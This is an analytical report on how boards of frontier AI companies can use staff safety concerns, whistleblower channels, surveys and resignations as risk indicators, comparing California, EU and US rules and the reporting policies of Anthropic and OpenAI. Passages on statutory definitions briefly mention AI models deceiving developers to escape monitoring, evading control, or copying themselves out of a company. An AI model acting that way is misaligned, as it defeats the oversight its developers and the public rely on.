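# Staff safety concerns, speak-up channels and departures as risk indicators at AI companies

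## What staff concerns can tell the board of an AI company

Companies that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) employ people who deal with its dangers in their daily work, including researchers who test the models, engineers who protect them, and managers who decide when a model is ready for release. Some of these employees develop a safety concern, which is a belief that a model, practice or decision of their company could cause serious harm or breaks a safety commitment the company has made. An employee with a safety concern may tell a manager, file a report, reveal it in a staff survey, resign over it, or do nothing.

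The board of directors supervises the executives and can usually replace them, so it has good reason to want to know about staff concerns. A company can count much of what employees do about their concerns, and hospitals and banks have been doing this for longer than AI companies have. How much a board can learn from these counts, and where they could mislead it, matters most at frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

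### What employees see first

Before anyone outside the company can use a model, staff know how it behaved in testing, which tests the company shortened or skipped to meet a date, and who could have copied its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, so anyone who has them has the model). Outsiders learn little of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on public disclosure. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. The report also notes that it was unclear whether leading developers had adopted several basic security practices, including access controls and the detection of insider threats. Someone on the testing team can often recall the details of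 pre-release testing that the public needs to know: how long outside evaluators had with the model, how much access they had, whether the developer paid them and what it allowed them to disclose.

Most of what the public learns comes from the developer, which discloses it by choice, by industry custom or because a rule requires it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that disclosure by employees is the exception. They cite a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies, along with other AI researchers, argued for "a right to warn" about the technology.

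Directors are better placed than the public to learn of staff concerns because the board can ask for any document and call in any employee, but they have to know what to ask for. They meet only at intervals, and most of the papers they read come from the executives they supervise. A tester with a doubt tells a team lead, who tells an executive, who may include a line about it in the board's papers. Each of them has a reason to shorten the message, and a team lead with a launch date also has a reason to soften it.

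Standard advice on risk reporting accepts much of this filtering. Beasley, Branson and Hancock (2010) wrote *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* for COSO, a body sponsored by American accounting and auditing associations. They advise boards to follow only the indicators for the company's largest risks, often in aggregated form. This is sensible, since no director can read everything, but it means that the board hears about a skipped test only if several people each decide to pass it on. The guide also warns that the people who manage a risk from day to day are the least objective source of data about it, though they are sometimes the only source.

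A safety concern is a reason to investigate, even though the employee who raises it may be wrong. A tester may not know that another team ran the supposedly missing test, or that an executive considered the objection and had reason to reject it.

### Key risk indicators

Boards deal with problems of this kind through key risk indicators, which are measures that management or the board receives regularly because a change in them may warn of rising risk. The useful ones are leading indicators, which change before harm occurs, unlike lagging indicators, which change afterwards.

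Beasley and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that sells on credit. The sum it wrote off last quarter because customers did not pay is a lagging indicator, since the loss has already happened. The financial results of its 25 largest customers can serve as a leading indicator, because a customer whose business is shrinking may stop paying next year. (The guide calls measures of the first sort key performance indicators and reserves the word "risk" for the second, but the distinction is the same.)

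To find leading indicators, the guide recommends starting from a bad event and working backwards. In its example, a company breaches the conditions of its loans. Falling sales and a shortage of cash appear shortly before the breach, while changes in prices, labour trouble and turnover among key staff appear earlier. Indicators closer to the root cause give management more time to act. The guide listed departures as an early warning in 2010, in an example unrelated to AI.

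The same exercise for a frontier developer might start with a released model that gives a criminal dangerous help, then work backwards. Before the release, the company cut short the tests that would have caught the problem. Before that, the testing team lost several people, or lost an argument about the schedule. The main reason to watch staff signals is that objections and resignations could reveal the earliest steps, while a count of serious incidents would capture only the last.

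The earlier a signal appears before a harm, the more innocent explanations it has. For example, people also leave testing teams for better pay or a shorter commute. Whether a signal is leading or lagging depends on the event it is compared with. A resignation over a skipped test is a lagging signal of the decision to skip it, but a leading signal of any harm from the release.

Beasley and colleagues advise weighting each indicator by how well it has forecast past events. They concede that a company typically has no internal data on risks it has never experienced. An AI company cannot check its resignation figures against a history of its own catastrophes, which is one reason to look at industries that have had more of them.

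Documents on AI safety often use the term "risk indicator" more narrowly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes key risk indicators as "measurable signals that serve as proxies for risks". It pairs each indicator threshold with a threshold for safeguards, so that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, its protections must reach a certain level too. The signal can be a benchmark, which is a set of tasks that the developer gives to the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies of AI companies, says that one company's indicators "only mention model capabilities" and gives that company a score of zero for quantitative thresholds.

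Staff signals fit the broad definition of a risk indicator because they stand in for a risk that nobody can measure directly. But they are harder to use than benchmarks. A developer can rerun a benchmark and expect a similar score, whereas the number of concerns raised depends on whether staff choose to speak up. It is also hard to say how much danger three concerns in a quarter would indicate.

### Four families of signal

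The traces that staff leave fall into four families, and no single part of the company holds the data on all of them.

- Employees raise concerns in the ordinary course of work, with a manager, in a release review or in an internal discussion, and a company can count these objections and what became of them. Line managers hold the information, much of it in their heads or in scattered documents, so a total may not exist.
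- Employees also use formal channels such as a hotline, a web form or a designated officer, and here the company counts the cases opened and how they ended. The compliance or legal department usually keeps the files and sends totals to the board, unless the channel leads to a director in the first place.
- In surveys, the company counts the share of respondents who agree with a statement, for example that they would feel comfortable raising a safety concern. The people team (human resources) or an outside firm holds the answers, and the people team generally decides how finely to break them down.
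- Departures usually appear as an attrition rate, which is the number of people who left in a period divided by the average headcount in that period. The people team has the records and the notes of exit interviews, while the board tends to hear promptly only about senior leavers.

A speak-up channel is any route a company offers for raising concerns, such as a talk with a manager or an anonymous hotline. Whistleblowing is a narrower term for reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside the company or to an outside body, through a route with legal or policy protection.

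European policy already treats some of these signals as evidence. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Another sign is that staff actively use the internal channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports. In its summary of what the Code expects, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also mentions internal challenges to decisions, which belong to the first family.

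Different people hold the data, so a manager may know of the objections in one team but not its survey results, and compliance may never learn that a person who filed a report has since resigned. Beasley and colleagues think it unlikely that any single indicator will capture a developing risk, and they recommend reading several together. They add that everyone who collects the data must share one definition of what to collect. Sharing a definition is harder for staff concerns than for unpaid bills. One team lead may record every sceptical question in a release review as a concern and another only written objections, so the sum of their counts would mean very little.

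### Speaking, leaving and staying silent

The families of indicators are also linked because they reflect choices that staff make. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of such choices. A customer whose product gets worse, or a member of an organisation in decline, can leave (exit) or complain and try to change things (voice). Voice is more informative because a complaint comes with reasons, while management learns from an exit only that something is wrong. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and, in Hirschman's account, more inclined to speak.

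Staff use voice when they raise concerns or file formal reports, and exit when they leave. Survey answers are voice the employer asks for, and they may include the views of staff who have neither spoken up unprompted nor left.

Hirschman expected that the easier it is to leave, the less people will bother to complain. His example was a public school whose teaching gets worse. The parents who care most about quality, and can pay, move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who could have said exactly where it was failing. Safety staff with good offers elsewhere resemble those parents. Suppose that five members of a team of twenty raise all its concerns, two each per quarter, and that three of the five then resign. The next quarter, the team raises four concerns instead of ten. A board that sees only this 60% fall may take it for progress, though nothing about the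 models has changed. The board would have got a different impression from the attrition rate for the quarter in which the three left, which was about 16%.

The choice between leaving and speaking up depends largely on what a person stands to lose by each. In a later essay with the same main title, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had thought of exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty is present, and of voice as typically taking time, effort and perhaps money. This describes a shopper better than an employee. Someone who resigns gives up a salary and colleagues, and someone who speaks up risks being seen as disloyal by a manager who controls their pay and prospects. Because both options can look bad, scholars of employment have added a further response, which some call toleration, in which the employee knows of the problem but stays and says nothing.

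Exit does not always reduce voice. In East Germany in 1989, the wave of people leaving the country led those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets, and Hirschman later acknowledged that exit had not undermined voice there. A prominent resignation could have a similar effect in a company if colleagues who had kept quiet begin to object. A fall in one family of indicators may well show up as a rise in another, but a board cannot assume that it will.

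Whether staff speak up depends a good deal on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors and raise problems without being punished or humiliated. The survey finding in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, that staff are "comfortable raising concerns", is similar but not identical. An employee might feel comfortable writing to an anonymous hotline because nobody on the team would dare to raise the matter in a meeting.

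Retaliation is any adverse treatment of a person because they raised a concern. The Code's examples are termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. Its clause is about people who take information on systemic risks to the authorities, but an employee who has only spoken to a manager can also suffer retaliation, perhaps through a poor performance review whose motive nobody can prove. The Code's glossary also lists disgruntled employees as possible insider threats, along with industrial spies and models that copy themselves out of the company. Developers do have to guard their model weights against their own staff, but employees who know that the security team watches for disgruntlement may avoid raising concerns for fear of seeming disgruntled.

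A quarter without any safety reports is therefore hard to interpret. Staff may have seen nothing to worry about, or they may have seen something but been afraid to report it or thought that reporting would change nothing. Beasley and colleagues want each indicator to give an unambiguous view of its risk, and they suggest colouring it green, yellow or red for the board, but nobody could choose a colour from the number of safety reports alone. The Code lists a channel that staff actively use as a healthy sign, so it at least avoids treating a quiet channel as good news.

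## What the law requires when an employee raises a safety concern

Few laws require an AI company to tell its directors about a safety concern. California's requirement is the clearest, but it covers only concerns that certain employees file through one particular channel. European law sets deadlines for responding to the employee but doesn't require the company to inform its board. American securities law gives directors of listed companies a role in handling complaints about accounting, but testers' concerns are rarely about accounting.

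Most whistleblower law protects people who report that someone has broken the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that such law was of little use to the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

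An example makes the differences between the regimes easier to see. Suppose a tester at a large developer in California finds, two weeks before a release, that the model gives detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. The tester's manager reads the results and decides to go ahead with the release.

### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee justified protecting insiders by pointing to the models' complexity and opacity and the lack of comprehensive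 oversight of their development.

The whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The tester in the example is almost certainly a covered employee.

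A covered employee can report either of two things. One is a breach of the transparency rules in SB 53. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, which need not involve any breach of law. For a risk to count as catastrophic, it must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the statute lists:

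- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The tester can report the virus result to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a more senior manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The developer may not retaliate against the tester for any of these reports. But if the tester tells a senior manager, the statute does not require that manager to tell the board.

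The law involves the board only through a separate requirement that large frontier developers provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, requires the company to give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation and on what it has done in response. For anonymous reports, the company therefore needs a way to contact someone it cannot identify. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.

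The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* describes what directors receive as "summaries", but the statute's wording is "disclosures and responses". A company that sends only summaries is relying on a reading that this wording does not obviously support. A summary stating that a tester "raised a question about biological evaluations" also gives a director much less information than the tester's own account.

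If the company shared its last quarterly batch of reports a week before the tester filed, the directors may not see this one for almost three months, by which time the model will have been on sale for more than two. The statute requires reporting at least once a quarter, so a company can tell its directors sooner, but it doesn't require faster reporting when a danger is imminent.

The company has no duty to share the report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. If the tester accuses the chief executive, for example, the other officers and directors must still receive the report. The law does not expressly forbid sharing it with the accused person, so a careful company would need its own rule against doing so.

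The penalties for failing to inform directors look weak. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to seek up to $1 million per violation for failures such as making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaching the developer's published safety framework. The duty to inform directors each quarter is in the Labor Code and is not among the violations that carry this penalty. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the maximum fine for breaching the Labor Code's whistleblower protections at $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The paper adds that a lawsuit by the employee may deter retaliation better than the fine.

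In such a lawsuit, the employee has to show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. Shifting the burden to the developer matters because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. The new rule may not help in a case like hers, because a child-safety concern about a consumer product would not normally meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

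From 1 January 2027, SB 53 also requires California's Attorney General to send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about covered employees' reports. It will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it will leave out concerns that stay inside a company. Because the information is aggregated, a board may not be able to tell how its company compares with others. SB 53 exempts the individual reports from California's public-records law.

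### Who is left out, and how grave the danger must be

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the definition of a covered employee excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and staff whose work does not directly address critical incidents. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments removed contractors from the protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Excluding contractors leaves a real gap because developers often use them to attack models in search of weaknesses. If the tester in the example worked for an outside evaluation firm, a confidentiality agreement could bar them from warning the board. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, say legislators dropped protections for such firms at the last minute.

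For employees, the gap may be smaller than it looks. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps anyone in information security, because stolen weights can lead to a critical incident. A court may have to settle this. California's older whistleblower law also protects every employee who reports a breach of law to the government, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, and SB 53 has greatly expanded what counts as a breach. A large developer must now comply with the safety framework it publishes. If its framework commits it to a certain biological test before each release and it skips the test, an engineer on an unrelated team can report this with legal protection, whether or not 50 lives are at stake. LawAI is less sure that this engineer can use the anonymous process, which is the one that leads to the directors.

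The threshold of harm is harder to defend. LawAI calls the figure of more than 50 people unprecedented and observes that, under this wording, a risk of 49 deaths that the company ignores seems not to be serious enough to report. A danger that kills hundreds of people separately over months might not qualify, because the harm must come from a single incident. A huge cyberattack that a human directs from start to finish might not qualify either, because the definition covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

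Luskin also argues that whistleblowers would need more than a good-faith belief, and that this departs from standard whistleblower law. LawAI considers the test, "reasonable cause to believe", friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing Californian law. LawAI seems right about the standard of proof, since the tester does not have to show that the model would actually kill anyone. But the belief has to be about a catastrophe of a defined size and kind, and that requirement may well deter an employee from risking their career to report something that might not happen.

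An employee can use the anonymous process with only a good-faith belief, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. A tester who reports an honest hunch may therefore have no retaliation claim under Section 1107.1 if someone works out who wrote the report. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to identify the author, especially if few people have access to the channel, and the statute does not explicitly forbid them from trying. The statute also doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so a company could have the channel run by its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company.

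Ganz and Koch complain more broadly that SB 53 puts the burden of reporting concrete dangers on employees when it should be on companies. A developer must summarise its risk assessments but has no duty to report a specific danger before harm occurs. They concede that good implementation could change this, because the state's Office of Emergency Services could demand more detailed assessments. They also cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. That finding is only suggestive without the number of respondents.

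Through the quarterly sharing, directors see only the concerns that covered employees chose to report through one channel, and not concerns that went to managers. LawAI counts this sharing among the law's strengths, but overstates what it does by saying it gives the board "an accurate overview of employees' concerns".

### The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive

Now suppose the tester works in the developer's Paris office on a French contract. The Whistleblowing Directive (2019/1937) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the Directive that it covers anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former employees. An outside evaluator whom SB 53 does not cover could therefore be protected in Europe.

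Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel and appoint an impartial person or department to handle reports. The appointee must acknowledge each report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and give feedback within three months. The company owes these duties to the person who reported. The Directive does not require anyone to tell the board, although it protects board members who blow the whistle. A company that does inform its directors must still keep the identities of the reporter and anyone accused confidential.

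Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. Before then, an employee of an AI company had to fit the concern under another heading, such as product safety or data protection. The tester still needs reasonable grounds to think that the company has broken a rule, such as the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. This matters because staff may be the only people who know about an unreleased model. Member states may also be slow to update their national laws to match.

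The tester can go straight to a public authority without using the company's channel first. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a reporting tool at its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that people with a professional connection to a provider can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether the case is within its competence, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. For about the first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no automatic protection from retaliation, because the Directive did not yet apply to the AI Act.

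None of these steps leads to the company's board either, and the directors may first learn of the concern when the AI Office asks questions. Those questions now carry more weight because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), formal powers of investigation and enforcement have backed the duties of general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026. The directors could also learn of the concern from a newspaper, because the Directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, including when earlier reports have brought no appropriate response in time, usually within three months, or when the danger to the public is imminent. National laws differ on the details, but the board of a company with European staff has good reason to ask which reports are close to the deadline.

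### What signing the Code of Practice commits a company to

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) covers more of a company's internal practices than the Directive does. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and lists examples of what would indicate one. Besides the anonymous surveys and "actively used" reporting channels already mentioned, the list includes leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, open challenge to decisions about systemic risk, enough independence for the people who assess that risk, and a yearly reminder to workers of the whistleblower policy. These examples are joined by "and/or", so a signatory could claim a healthy risk culture without running a survey. The Code also does not specify how many reports would make a channel "actively used", or what share of staff must feel comfortable raising concerns.

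Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and reports that Meta declined. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, even for signatories. A company that does not sign must show that it complies by other means, perhaps by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The Commission has warned such companies that they may receive more requests for information.

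Under the Code, a company is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, it gives oversight of systemic risk management to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance that the processes are adequate. Because that assurance concerns the processes, the committee could receive a favourable report on the company's testing procedures and hear nothing about the tester who thinks the virus result should have stopped the release. Still, a committee with this responsibility would have good reason to ask for the survey results and the record of reports.

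### Listed companies and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a listed company's audit committee, the independent directors who oversee the accounts, to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must be able to submit such concerns confidentially and anonymously. The committee may let a compliance officer sort the complaints, so the directors may not read every one. The Act sets no deadline for answering the employee.

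The subject is limited to accounting because Congress wanted to protect investors from false accounts, so the tester's virus result falls outside it. The result could come closer to that subject if the company had told investors that it never releases a model with such a result, since a false statement of that kind may be securities fraud. Sarbanes-Oxley separately protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. Luskin notes that the act spells out its remedies, which include reinstatement, back pay with interest and special damages, more fully than SB 53 does.

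A frontier developer such as Anthropic takes on these duties when it lists its shares on an American exchange. It must then have a complaint procedure overseen by directors, but only for accounting concerns. The board could let the same committee hear concerns about models, which would be a modest change once the procedure exists, but Sarbanes-Oxley does not require it.

### Proposals in Congress, other states and the White House accord

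Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill was still pending after he tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, so the tester would have a much simpler case under it than under SB 53. But its purpose is to prevent retaliation, and it would not require the company to pass the concern to its directors.

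A draft federal law could weaken the quarterly sharing rule in California's Labor Code. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the draft, says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become a federal matter. It is unclear whether that would include the Labor Code rule. A companion bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. Its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November 2026.

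New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's SB 53, but with more detailed safety frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of 15 days. The deadline applies to developers only after an incident, so an employee's warning does not start it. New York's general whistleblower law may matter more to staff. LawAI says it covers contractors and protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

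In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Staff concerns might naturally go to such a committee, but an employee could not go to court to require this.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Whom it covers | Deadline | Must the board hear of the concern? |
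|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, anonymous process | Employees responsible for critical-incident risk at large frontier developers | Monthly update to the reporter; sharing with directors at least quarterly | Yes, except any director whom the report accuses |
| SB 53, report to a manager or the Attorney General | The same group at any frontier developer; all employees for breaches of law | None | No |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Anyone who learns of a breach of EU law through work; internal channels from 50 workers | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback in 3 months | No |
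| AI Office reporting tool | People with a professional connection to an AI provider | Receipt in 7 working days, decision on competence in 14, feedback in 3 months (exceptionally 6) | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Staff of companies that sign | None for staff concerns | No, though a board committee or similar body should oversee risk management |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies with accounting or auditing complaints | None | The audit committee must set up the procedure, but not for model safety |
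| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | None | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | None for telling directors | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatory companies | None in law | No legal duty |

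## How AI companies' own reporting channels work

The law leaves most of a reporting channel's design to the company, so what happens to the tester's warning about the virus result depends mainly on the employer's policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, looked for such policies at nine developers. According to its *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic had published one by June 2026. Both companies offer an anonymous route and forbid retaliation, but they differ over what staff can report and who judges the reports, so counts of safety reports from the two companies would measure different things.

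### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety framework

In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate policy on how to report suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes the process. People could report a suspected breach anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside supplier. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's own behaviour. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though AIWI thinks it also covers research partners and outside evaluators.

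Anthropic released a revised version internally in February 2026 and later posted it. The company told the Future of Life Institute that the revision adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally about a possible breach. For example, an employee who is unsure whether the framework required a certain test can now ask before deciding whether to report.

There is a good case for informal talks. Many suspicions rest on a misunderstanding that a colleague who knows the framework can clear up in a few minutes, and an employee who would never accuse anyone of a breach may still be willing to ask a question. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, says they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, before they try an official channel. A company that makes the first conversation easier will probably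 hear of problems sooner.

The drawback of informal talks is that they leave no report unless someone files one. Suppose ten employees ask informally about possible breaches in one quarter. Seven get a convincing answer, two are unconvinced but let the matter drop, and one files a report. The count for the quarter is one, the same as if one employee had filed a report and nobody had asked anything informally. A board would most want to know about the two who gave up. The company could tally informal questions by topic and outcome, without names, but some employees might ask less freely if they knew about the tally.

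The count is narrower still because the channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is why AIWI calls the reporting policy partial. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a separate, unpublished internal policy covers breaches of law, company policies and company standards. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency system for incidents of harmful use and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. If the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to act on a result like the tester's and a manager ignored it, the tester could report a breach. But if the manager followed the Responsible Scaling Policy and the tester thought it was too weak, there would be no breach to report. The tester would have to raise the objection in the forum or with a manager, even though it could be more serious than a breach.

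The scope also changes whenever the company rewrites the framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current one, took effect on 8 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if certain dangers were near. Once a company removes a promise, staff can no longer report it for breaking that promise, so the number of reports could fall without any improvement in conduct. Comparisons of report numbers between years therefore need to account for which version was in force in each.

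Under the December policy, reports went by default to the executive responsible for the framework, who had a stake in the outcome because any confirmed breach would have happened while he was in charge. One advantage of this arrangement is that the officer knows the framework better than almost anyone and could presumably get a problem fixed quickly, whereas a director would first need to have it explained. Still, if a board is told that no breach was found, it ought to know who reached that conclusion. The Future of Life Institute gave the revised policy 5 out of 10 for the recipient's impartiality, but full marks for the investigators' independence, expertise and resources.

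The institute also gave Anthropic zero for deadlines to acknowledge reports and give feedback on them, and zero for a right to appeal. California law still entitles some staff to monthly updates, but without a deadline for the outcome, a company can leave an awkward report open, which then counts as neither confirmed nor rejected.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI published its policy after a public dispute about what its departing staff had to sign. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that former employees were forbidden to criticise the company for life. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, which relayed the report, people who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

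According to AIWI, OpenAI then dropped these non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic also removed such clauses from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns.

A second complaint followed in July 2024, when whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, citing the Washington Post, reports their claim that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to waive their right to whistleblower compensation. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer. It published its reporting policy a few months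 later.

Under these agreements, someone who resigned over safety before mid-2024 may have signed away the right to explain why, so a board should treat silence from that period as poor evidence that people who left were content. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures, though not internal reports or reports to regulators. It also said it now has non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides have agreed to them.

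### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

The first published version, OpenAI (2024), was three pages long. Staff could go to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service the company opened in April 2024. OpenAI investigated alleged misconduct, including breaches of law or company policy on AI safety, and sent certain categories to the board's Audit Committee. But it referred objections to "business or policy decisions", including product launches, to the team in charge of the subject, so an objection to releasing the virus-capable model would probably have gone back to the people who decided to release it.

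The current version, OpenAI (2026), dates from 12 January 2026 and runs to 13 pages. It creates a separate category for AI safety concerns, defined as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The tester no longer has to allege that anyone broke a rule. The concern would take this route:

1. The tester raises it in ordinary discussion. OpenAI prefers this because judging such a concern takes a lot of context.
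2. If the tester is uncomfortable with that or thinks the issue needs more attention, the next stop is the Compliance team, either directly or anonymously through the Integrity Line. Compliance can write back to an anonymous reporter without learning who it is.
3. Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject, to establish whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information.
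4. Compliance may conclude that the decision was properly made. Otherwise it may take the matter to senior leadership, to an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.
5. Compliance tells the reporter when the review is over.

The third step examines how the company made its decision, a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If the manager consulted everyone they should have, Compliance can close the case without anyone ruling on whether the tester was right. OpenAI states that the process is not a formal investigation. The substantiation rate, a common measure of reporting channels, is the share of closed reports in which an investigation confirmed the allegation wholly or partly. It has no clear meaning here because these reviews don't investigate or confirm allegations.

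OpenAI has a reasonable argument for working this way. Experts can disagree in good faith about whether a model is too dangerous to release, and a compliance officer is badly placed to settle the matter. Compliance can do a good job of checking that the right people have the facts. But the board's committee hears of a concern only if Compliance thinks it appropriate, so directors depend on Compliance's judgment and may never see how it decides which concerns to pass on.

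OpenAI still treats an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" (its safety framework) as a safety concern. A skipped test could go in either category, depending on whether someone thinks the team skipped it on purpose. That judgement comes before anyone has looked into the facts, and it determines whether there will be an investigation.

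It also determines how soon the reporter hears back. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. AIWI praised these deadlines and the Future of Life Institute gave full marks for them, but the part of the policy on safety concerns has none, although a tester who writes two weeks before a release needs an answer more urgently than most.

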